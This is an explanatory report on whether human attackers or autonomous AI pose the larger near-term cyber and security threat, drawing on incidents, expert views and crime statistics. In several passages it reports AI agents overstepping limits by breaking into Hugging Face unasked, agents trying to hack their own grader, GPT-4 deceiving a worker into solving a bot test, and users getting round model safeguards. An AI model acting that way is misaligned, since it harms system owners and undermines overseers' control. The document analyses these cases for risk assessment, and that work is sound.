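# Human attackers and autonomous AI: which is the larger near-term threat?

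## Which attackers and which AI are being compared?

Governments have long had to guard against cyberattacks, bombings and sabotage by people who wanted to do damage. In September 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether AI systems acting on their own might soon be as dangerous or more so. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Sabin reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) that several security professionals thought this far-fetched or nearly impossible. State and criminal hackers, meanwhile, were already using swarms to automate their own attacks.

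An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running programs or browsing websites, to reach a goal. A swarm is many agents working together on one task. Amodei worried that a swarm would build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one attacker controls. The attacker uses these computers to flood a website with traffic, send spam or break into other machines, usually without the owners noticing.

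"Near term" means from now to about the end of 2028. That is also the horizon of the latest British government assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. (The NCSC is the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's authority on computer security.)

### The two sides

Human attackers are criminal groups, terrorists and hostile states, with or without AI tools. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of the company's models by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they illustrate the kinds of attacker but are a poor guide to how common each kind is.

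Much of what such people do to computer networks needs no AI. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into an organisation's network, scramble its files and demand payment for the key that restores them. Often they also copy the files and threaten to publish them. One such attack, on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, led to widespread fuel shortages. *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), lists it alongside North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures, which began with deceptive emails to chosen targets.

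Other attacks rely on a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. A good zero-day is valuable to criminals and spies because defenders have no patch to install. Governments most fear attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, power plants and freezers. An intruder in these systems may be able to shut off the water supply, whereas one in an office network can steal or scramble data. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. CeSIA cites it as the kind of operation that once took years and millions of dollars.

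The other side of the comparison is the autonomous AI attacker, or rogue AI, which is an AI system that carries out harmful acts no person asked for. Engineers also use "autonomous" for any system that works for a long time without supervision. If a thief tells an AI agent to rob a bank and the agent spends three days breaking in unsupervised, the agent is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the thief is the attacker because the robbery was the thief's idea. The agent would be an autonomous AI attacker if it tried to rob the bank when its user had asked for something else.

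### Three comparisons that people run together

Someone who says that hackers are a bigger problem than rogue AI could mean any of three things.

The comparison could be between human attackers *without* AI and an autonomous AI. Human attackers have a long record of ransomware, espionage and terrorism, while autonomous AI attackers have barely appeared. This comparison is a useful baseline because it shows how much damage the weaknesses of networks and institutions already allow. But it understates the human threat, because by late 2026 many human attackers have AI.

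The comparison could be between human attackers who use AI and an AI that acts autonomously. An important early case of the first is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* calls this a major escalation from earlier misuse, when attackers had AI write malicious programs or improve their phishing emails. For human attackers, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more they achieve with AI than without it.

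Human attackers can also choose which AI models to use. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for abuse and cut off abusers. Developers cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Sabin that in a number of cases malicious users had run into Claude's safeguards and moved to open models.

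The main comparison here is between human attackers using AI and an autonomous AI. It is difficult because the same progress can increase both threats. A model that gets better at finding software flaws is more useful to a thief, and also more dangerous if it starts attacking things without being asked. Evidence that models are improving therefore does not by itself show which threat is larger. That requires evidence about how quickly people put the new abilities to harmful use and how often models do harm that nobody requested.

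In mixed cases, a person launches an agent that then exceeds its orders. This happened in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People had started the agents and given them a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and according to Amodei, the targets were unrelated to the task.

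Testers launched those agents. Attacks are harder to classify when a criminal launches the agent. Suppose a gang sends an agent to extort money from one firm, and the agent spreads to a hospital that the gang never mentioned. The attack on the firm is the gang's. The damage at the hospital fits the definition of an autonomous AI attack, since no person asked for it, yet it would not have happened without the gang. And if the gang told the agent to get money wherever it could, then the gang arguably did ask for it. No definition will sort every such case, so any tally of the two threats has to state how it counted the mixed ones.

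Public debate rarely separates these comparisons. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) criticizes an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus for conflating several recent news stories. One was about banks seeing more AI agents access accounts, and another was about cyberattacks in Japan in which the government suspected AI had played a part. The bank story shows why conflation matters. An agent that logs into a bank account may be working for a thief or for the account's owner, or it may have ended up there while doing an unrelated task. The number of logins alone is no evidence of which explanation is right.

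### Misuse and misalignment

Underneath the comparisons lies a difference in what causes the harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by who or what bears primary responsibility. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. In misalignment, the system pursues something other than what people wanted, and the harm comes about even though their intentions were good. (Grey and Segerie add a category of systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which have no attacker and so fall outside the present question.)

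An AI can be misaligned without any wish to hurt people. A common form of misalignment is specification gaming, in which a system scores well by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the "grader", the program that was to evaluate their performance. An agent that breaks into a computer to improve its test score can still do real damage to the computer's owner.

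Sorting by cause is useful because different causes call for different remedies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends instead on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A model could do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, a perfectly obedient model with no safeguards would not rebel, but criminals could easily misuse it.

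Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the sorting is a teaching device. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit a single category. They also point out that misuse can cause misalignment, for instance when someone corrupts a model's training process.

### How analysts size a threat

Security analysts commonly break a threat into intent (whether someone wants to do the harm), capability (whether they have the skill and means) and opportunity (whether the target is open to them). If any of the three is missing, there is no attack, however great the other two are.

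Human attackers differ in intent, capability and opportunity. Terrorist groups have usually had more intent than capability, so any sign that AI is raising their capability gets attention. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that terrorists were already using AI for this purpose, as Khanna reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). Some states have the capability but hold back. CeSIA describes "cyberattack overhangs", in which a devastating attack is possible and the attacker's own restraint, more than any defence, has prevented it. Its example is the Chinese state hackers who, according to US authorities, have placed themselves inside critical American infrastructure. They have the capability and opportunity to attack, but the Chinese government has chosen to hold back, and a war could quickly change that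 decision.

According to the UK NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The same scheme fits an autonomous AI with some adjustment. Intent becomes whether training has left the system with a tendency to act against people's wishes. Opportunity becomes what the system can reach, such as an internet connection, passwords and computing power. Developers have some control over that access. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, says that companies can monitor agents and constrain their permissions, with some loss of capability and speed. Amodei also separates an AI's tendencies from its capability. In his view, the Hugging Face swarm was already misaligned enough for a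 catastrophe and lacked only the capability.

To compare threats of very different kinds, analysts multiply the chance of an event by the damage it would do. The product is the expected harm. Take two threats with invented numbers. Criminal gangs carry out 1,000 attacks a year at a cost of $5 million each, which makes $5 billion a year, and it arrives with great regularity. The other threat is a single event that would do $300 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year:

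0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion a year.

On these figures the gangs are the larger threat. But if the yearly chance of the rare event is 2 percent, its expected harm is $6 billion, which makes it the larger threat. The two threats are equal when that chance is about 1.7 percent.

This is tail risk, the risk from rare events so damaging that they can outweigh all the common ones. Experience does little to show how likely such events are. Ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 1 percent, and about 82 percent of the time if it were 2 percent. Ten years without an event would therefore be almost no evidence about which chance is right, although the ranking in the example depends on it. People who disagree about rogue AI often disagree about a probability of this kind, which they have to estimate from arguments and near misses because there is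 no long record to count.

Expected harm also ignores how quickly losses arrive. Sixty years of the gangs would cost the same $300 billion as one occurrence of the rare event, but a country can absorb $5 billion a year far more easily than the whole sum in a week. Someone who cares about that difference will give rare disasters extra weight. Human attackers could cause such disasters too. A terrorist group could release an engineered virus, or a state could switch off a rival's power grid, and either event would be just as rare and possibly as destructive.

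### What "larger" can mean

Even with perfect numbers, the answer would depend on what one counts.

The simplest measure is the number of incidents. Human attackers have a much longer record of these, but a count gives a stolen password the same weight as a pipeline shutdown, and it depends heavily on which incidents it includes. McCallum spoke of a fourfold rise in threats from hostile states, but that figure measures threats rather than damage. The AI Incident Database, which Grey and Segerie cite, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, but these include car crashes and biased hiring software, which most readers would not call attacks.

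Financial loss is a better measure of an incident's severity, but it can also mislead. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, cancelled operations and did over $5 billion of damage, by CeSIA's figure, with no attacker involved. A large loss may reflect the world's reliance on one piece of software more than the strength of whoever or whatever caused it.

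Ranking threats by deaths gives yet another order. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that no zero-day exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. A botnet could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and kill few people, while an engineered disease might begin with a single incident and kill millions. The botnet might rank first by money, whoever controlled it, but it would rank well behind the disease by deaths.

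The last measure is the worst case. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it would affect about a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) but leave recovery possible. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Their existential scenarios include AI systems that permanently disempower humanity, which is the most extreme rogue AI case, and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. People could create such a regime by misusing AI, so this measure also includes a threat from humans.

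Worst cases need a probability attached before anyone can compare them, since otherwise the comparison favors whoever imagines the grimmer story. One workable approach would be to compare the worst event that each threat has at least, say, a one in a thousand chance of causing before the end of 2028. Two people could then agree that a rogue AI might in principle do more harm than any terrorist, but disagree about whether such an event is that likely by then.

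## Why do many people think human attackers are the larger near-term threat?

Most people who rank human attackers first start from their much longer record, though they seldom set out all the steps between it and their conclusion. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer networks, institutions and public health have serious weaknesses.
2. Criminals, terrorists and hostile states want to exploit these weaknesses, and already do.
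3. AI is making those people more capable now.
4. Nobody has yet shown that an AI with harmful aims of its own could do comparable damage.
5. Therefore human attackers account for most of the risk in the near term.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about the present that investigators can check against records of attacks. Premise 4 is also empirical, but it is a claim that evidence is lacking. The conclusion is a forecast. It follows only if whatever nobody has shown so far remains unlikely or small until the end of 2028, an assumption that people rarely state.

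### Where the argument comes from

Gary Marcus made an early version of this argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023). He did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, to arrive soon, and he argued that nobody needs superhuman intelligence to do great damage. In his view, the damage someone can do depends on power, which is often a matter of access. For example, a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Marcus wanted people to think much harder about what criminals and terrorists might do with language models. He thought AI-assisted terrorism might lead to a nuclear war or to the deliberate release of a disease worse than COVID-19.

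The point about access applies to machines as well as people. In 2023 Marcus was already uneasy that a startup had raised $350 million to connect unreliable language models to almost any software. An agent with passwords and an internet connection has the kind of access he had in mind, even if no criminal is directing it. By October 2026 he was writing about the agents themselves, under a headline Lawson quotes about American banks "taking hits from AI agents". He had also declined to rank the risks, pointing out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis.

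In *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*, a December 2024 Wired article, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that the AI risks of 2025 would come from what people did with AI, not from AI acting on its own. They used "misuse" broadly, to include harm without an attacker. For example, lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the Dutch tax authority relied on an algorithm that wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Other examples involve malice, such as the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift that people made with a Microsoft tool by misspelling her name to get past its safeguards. The forecast held up fairly well. For instance, people were behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

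Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) states premise 4 in its strongest form, that AI models, even superintelligent ones, do nothing unless people tell them to. But the same article describes two cases in which an AI did something nobody had asked for. In the first, an example of specification gaming, a program that was supposed to win a computer race drove in circles collecting points instead. In the second, researchers told GPT-4 to get past a test that keeps out bots, and it pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve the test for it.

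Brookings called giving AI the right goals a major unsolved problem, but it put more urgent harms first because it thought there was plenty of time. In July 2025 it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. That reason is now much less convincing. Fourteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

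A more recent version of the argument leaves open whether AI is only a tool. Wilson (2026) interviewed security professionals that November for the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here*. Their pressing concern was that states and criminal groups were using AI to attack at a speed and scale the world was unprepared for. Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told Wilson that the situation was less bad than people like to imagine but "worse than most people realise". He thought defenders could win but were not going to.

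### How Kapoor and Narayanan changed their view

People still cite the Wired article, but its writers' position has since changed. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their outlook at length. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures, disputes six of their theses, including that society can label some risks speculative and then give them low priority, and that it shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

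After the incidents of summer 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded several mistakes in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They had paid too little attention to the dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, which they now call an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously.

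They still think human attackers are the larger near-term threat. They consider the incidents mainly a security problem, and think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on giving them better goals. They also say events matched a central prediction, because the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done. On this view, society will get warnings before disasters happen.

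By November 2026 they emphasised preparing for many dangers at once. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences centred on resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover). They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their own first tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. None of the four theses at the head of the essay ranks misuse above autonomous AI, so the 2024 article is out of date as a statement of their view.

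### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is well supported. Wilson reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI models to find flaws that had gone undetected for more than a decade in PHP, a programming language used by 70 percent of websites. Industrial systems are vulnerable too. Robert M. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that intruders are already operating inside them, and that state-backed groups are mapping their control loops, the circuits of sensors and controllers that keep a pressure or a temperature steady. Lee's claims call for some caution because his company sells protection against such intruders, but American officials have reported similar intrusions by Chinese hackers.

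However, the premise does little to support the conclusion that human attackers are the larger near-term threat, because an autonomous agent could exploit a flaw in PHP just as a criminal gang could.

The argument depends more on premise 2. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, and nobody disputes that people carried them out. The evidence is very strong for theft, extortion and espionage. It is much weaker for the worst things human attackers might do, such as releasing an engineered virus, which have no more precedent than a rogue AI disaster. Human attackers are well ahead of autonomous AI in the record of past harm, but that record is much less useful for comparing the worst cases.

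Most people agree with premise 3, at least in a mild form. Sabin found that everyone accepted that AI was making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more capable, without giving attackers new tactics. But the gain for ordinary criminals may be modest so far. According to Orange's research, AI ran none of those 7,500 attacks on its own, though some of the attackers may have used AI tools. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, told Wilson that hackers mostly use AI for phishing, which tricks people into handing over their passwords. He thinks few will pay to develop a zero-day when they can get in for free by phishing. He makes an exception for the leading states, which he suspects are stockpiling their best zero-days.

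If Hutchins is right, the argument still holds, because human attackers were doing great damage before they had AI. But it then depends on premise 2, and someone who thinks human attackers are the larger threat *because* AI has transformed them needs better evidence.

Premise 4 is poorly worded because it requires an AI with harmful aims of its own, and OpenAI's agents did not need such aims to break into Hugging Face. The premise should be about whether an AI has done, or could do, comparable damage without anyone requesting it, whatever its aim.

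So far no autonomous AI has caused large-scale harm. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the Hugging Face attack the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. The immediate consequences were limited, though Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Even Amodei, who treats the incident as a grave warning, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

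Whether an AI *could* do it is much harder to settle. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, criticised Amodei's prediction that a swarm might take over the internet. According to *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026), Martin argued that the scenario assumes thirty years of defences would be missing or would fail. These defences include monitoring, dividing networks into sealed-off parts, and joint operations by companies and police to dismantle botnets. Martin also saw no credible account of how one swarm would keep control of so many different kinds of equipment. Johnson quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as seeing "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere. The models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres.

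These are good objections to the idea that an escaped AI could take over the entire internet, but they are weaker against smaller disasters. An agent can break into a distant computer while its model stays in the developer's data centre, so it need not copy itself. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Madduluri's estimate isn't based on an actual case either, but damage of that size would bring the threat from autonomous AI close enough to that from human attackers to put their ranking in doubt.

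The remaining assumption, which is unstated, is that the next two years will resemble the record so far. Kapoor and Narayanan's experience is a reason not to be very confident in it. They knew the field well and expected gradual progress, but within eighteen months they were surprised by how quickly AI learned to hack.

### How many experts locate the danger in people?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common the argument is. It examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, said about the risks of AI. A September 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in December 2025, covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

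To recover the reasoning behind each guest's opinions, the researchers summarised the guest's statements about AI risk. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately split the summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared both results with the source and merged them. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They also added premises that the argument needed but the guest had left unsaid. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

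Of the study's 209 conclusions about existential risk, only eight, each from a different speaker, rested on the argument that the danger lies in human misuse. These speakers held that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, that the harm they do comes from human decisions, and that any danger to civilisation therefore starts with people. Even so, this was the second most common line of reasoning among speakers optimistic about existential risk. The most common, with ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

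Both optimists and pessimists worried about misuse. Three speakers whom the study classes as pessimists argued that AI would let malicious people cause a catastrophe. The two groups disagreed about whether misuse is a danger instead of autonomous AI or in addition to it.

The study also compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the sources of disagreement. Causal claims made up 40 percent of the basic disagreements about existential risk, and forecasts made up another 26 percent. Claims about the present made up only 19 percent, although they were 39 percent of all premises. The five-step argument fits this pattern, because people rarely dispute its factual premises but disagree about what an AI could do and how soon.

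A podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts. The interviews ended before the Hugging Face incident, and some are eight years old. The counts also concern existential risk, while this report asks about the next two years. The eight speakers relied on the claim that AI has no agency of its own, which is stronger than premise 4 and which the events of summer 2026 have made harder to defend.

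### Does danger from misuse mean that autonomous AI is safe?

The usual reply to the argument is that evidence that misuse is dangerous is not evidence that autonomous AI is safe. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an answer to a common question on the forum LessWrong, agrees that misuse is a serious problem but adds that technology also causes accidents when everyone means well. An arsonist can burn down a village, but a cooking fire can spread and burn down a city. Nuclear reactions can be used in bombs, and they can also cause a reactor to melt down.

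The reply is logically correct, since premises 1 to 3 could all be true whether autonomous AI is harmless or about to cause a disaster. But it defeats only a careless version of the argument. A more careful version bases its view of autonomous AI on premise 4, which the reply does not address. Showing that a second danger exists does not show that it is larger or that it will arrive by 2028.

Whether accidents or deliberate attacks do more harm depends on the technology. Accidental fires kill far more people than arson does, while nuclear bombs have killed far more than reactor accidents. These examples therefore don't help rank human attackers against autonomous AI.

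A harder problem for the argument is that the same hacking skills would serve both a thief and an AI agent acting unasked, so the stronger the evidence for premise 3, the less reassuring premise 4 is. Someone who says that AI is turning petty criminals into formidable hackers cannot also say that AI is too weak to do much harm alone, unless the criminals still supply something essential. They may, since people choose the targets, pay for the computing power and launder the money. If they don't, the case for ranking human attackers first has to rest on motive, because many people want to rob a bank and AI systems very rarely try to do so unasked.

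### Does worry about rogue AI distract from misuse?

Many people who make this argument also say that concern about autonomous AI draws attention away from misuse. Robert M. Lee made this point to Wilson, and the Wired article ended with a warning against "getting distracted by sci-fi worries". In the podcast study, four speakers said that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and takes attention from more concrete concerns.

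Whether fear of rogue AI distracts people from human attackers is a separate question from which threat is larger. Human attackers could be the larger threat even if nobody had been distracted from them. Fear of rogue AI could also lead a government to neglect ransomware, even if rogue AI turned out to be the larger threat. Good evidence of distraction would be money, staff or legislative time moving from human attacks to rogue AI.

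People offer mostly anecdotal evidence for this view. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, three prominent figures on AI risk, briefed American senators on the dangers of AI. Rob T. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that nobody from cybersecurity was present. (Rob T. Lee works at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and is not the Lee who runs Dragos.) The complaint seems fair, since much of the alarm concerned hacking. But it is only about who was invited to one meeting, and the meeting might not have happened without the alarm.

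Sean Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. He sees the same mistake in a recent House Intelligence Committee report that marked the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks with warnings about AI. If Lawson is right about the 1990s, vivid scenarios can mislead a government, but showing that they are doing so now would require current evidence.

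In a second essay, *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) perhaps unintentionally reveals a weakness in the claim that worry about rogue AI distracts people from cyberattacks. He criticises AI companies for rehearsing their response to an AI catastrophe, which they think would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson regards this as a script that cyber policy has followed without success for thirty years. Yet plans for restoring the water supply would be just as useful if a hostile state had shut it off, so worry about rogue AI is hardly a distraction from cyberattacks when it leads people to prepare for them.

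Other evidence also counts against the claim. Governments were losing interest in existential risk well before the summer of 2026. Brookings noted with approval that the AI summit in Paris in early 2025 had moved away from it. Cyber extortion still kept rising that year, so attention to rogue AI can hardly be the main reason defences are poor. Two months after Amodei's warning, the cyber arm of British intelligence was securing tens of thousands of fridges and freezers because hackers had attacked supermarket freezers across Europe. Amodei's essay also lists the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control.

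The claim may still be right about public debate, where attention is scarcer. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" at a time when businesses should be strengthening their systems. Brenner thinks exaggerated warnings also do damage by giving opponents an easy reason to dismiss the sound ones. But Brenner also warns against using doubts about the catastrophe as an excuse to ignore the risks that recent incidents have demonstrated.

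*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling AI agents rogue or misaligned, as AI companies did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, draws investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the decisions of the managers who built and ran the test. If so, talk of rogue AI could protect a company from blame, whether or not it also hinders the fight against criminals. By early November 2026, however, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states were all looking into the incident.

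## How much harm do criminals, terrorists and hostile states already cause?

The case for ranking human attackers first depends heavily on the damage they have already done. The FBI adds up the money victims report losing, security companies count break-ins, and terrorism researchers count deaths. Nobody has a good way to combine these counts into one total, and each misses a great deal. The figures below cover attacks with and without AI but exclude open warfare, whose harm would far exceed all the rest.

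### Criminals

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The losses were 26 percent higher than in 2024 and about five times as high as in 2020.

Fraud made up 85 percent of these losses, and most fraud works by persuading people to hand over their money. Very little was lost to hacking in the usual sense. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion. The scammer typically makes contact through a text message or a dating app, gains the victim's trust, and then shows the victim profits on a fake trading site. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears with everything. According to the FBI, organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most of these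 schemes and force trafficked people to do the work. The loss figure doesn't include the harm to those people.

The FBI classes data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, botnets and SIM swapping (moving a victim's phone number to the criminal's phone) as cyber threats. Together these accounted for about $518 million, or 2.5 percent of all reported losses. Fraudsters stole another $3 billion through business email compromise, in which they typically pose as a boss or a supplier to divert a company's payment. Some of these schemes begin with hacking, so the line between cyber threats and other fraud is blurry. Still, quoting the full $20.9 billion as the cost of hacking greatly exaggerates it.

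For ransomware, by contrast, the FBI calls its own figure "artificially low". About 3,600 victims reported losses totaling $32 million, an average of less than $9,000 each. That total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help with repairs. Some victims don't state a loss, and others report to an FBI field office, whose cases IC3 doesn't count.

In February 2024, a ransomware gang broke into Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put the total cost for the year at about $3 billion. That cost is roughly ninety times the losses the FBI recorded for all ransomware in 2025.

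Many victims of fraud don't go to the police either. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The group's estimate for crimes involving cryptocurrency, $80.7 billion, is also about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, so the group seems to have multiplied the FBI's numbers by a fixed factor to allow for unreported crime. If so, the estimate's accuracy depends on that factor, and the estimate could be much too high if people who lose large sums are more likely to report them.

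Counting attacks avoids the problem of estimating their financial cost. Charl van der Walt, the head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, told Wilson that the extortion attacks his team tracks rose from roughly 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025. In these attacks, hackers steal data to sell or to hold for ransom. The team counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 10,000 a year.

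Between 2020 and 2025, the number of active extortion groups rose from 33 to 114, while the average group went from about 45 attacks a year to about 62. Most of the growth in attacks therefore came from new groups. Van der Walt says attacks increased because more of the economy is now online, cybercrime has become more professional, and cryptocurrency has made it easier for hackers to get paid.

Researchers usually count extortion cases using the websites where gangs name victims to pressure them. Victims who pay quickly may never appear there, and gangs may invent victims to look more fearsome. Like other incident counts, these totals also don't measure the size of each incident, so they are better evidence that extortion is growing than of how much harm it does.

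Some criminal harm doesn't show up in any of these tallies. In 2018, someone connected to the drug cartel in the "El Chapo" case told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker, who offered a menu of services for exploiting phones and other devices. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes what the hacker did next:

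1. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel. One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché, a senior agent posted to the embassy.
2. From the official's phone number, the hacker obtained a record of calls made and received, along with the phone's location.
3. The hacker then used the city's own camera system to follow the official around and identify the people the official met.

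According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses. The audit doesn't give the number of deaths, and much of the account comes from a single informant. If the account is accurate, the hacker did more harm than most of the fraudsters in the FBI's figures, without stealing any money. The killings also depended on a cartel that already had people willing to kill.

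The Inspector General treated the case as part of a wider problem. The audit report warned that commercially available technology has made it easier than ever for criminal groups and less sophisticated countries to exploit the phone, travel and payment records that everyone leaves behind.

### Hostile states

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Wilson calls it the largest robbery in history. The chief suspect is the North Korean government. The analysis firm TRM Labs had "high confidence" that the thieves were TraderTraitor, an elite North Korean hacking unit (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). Within days, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the same group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

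The hackers seem to have broken in by ordinary means. Binance's early investigation suggested that they had compromised a software engineer's laptop, used it to get into the company's systems, and eventually gained the power to approve withdrawals. They then spent days swapping the money between currencies in thousands of transactions to hide where it came from.

The final loss will be smaller than the theft. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion by 23 November. Binance announced on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, so the remaining loss should fall mainly on the company rather than its customers. But the money that North Korea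 keeps does further harm. An FBI official said that stolen cryptocurrency supports the government's illicit activities.

The FBI also blames North Korea's TraderTraitor for stealing $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025. In November 2026, it blamed North Korea for a separate scheme that took $400 million by deceiving people, according to the Associated Press' *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). The Bybit theft, then the largest crypto theft on record, appears to be missing from the FBI's 2025 total for online crime, the best-known American statistic on the subject. It would most naturally belong under data breaches, but all the losses in that category come to only $435 million.

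States also attack essential services. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, Britain's NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. It believed that about 75 percent of them were linked to states. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave these figures in a 2026 lecture at RUSI. He named Russia, China and Iran as countries that increasingly target these systems.

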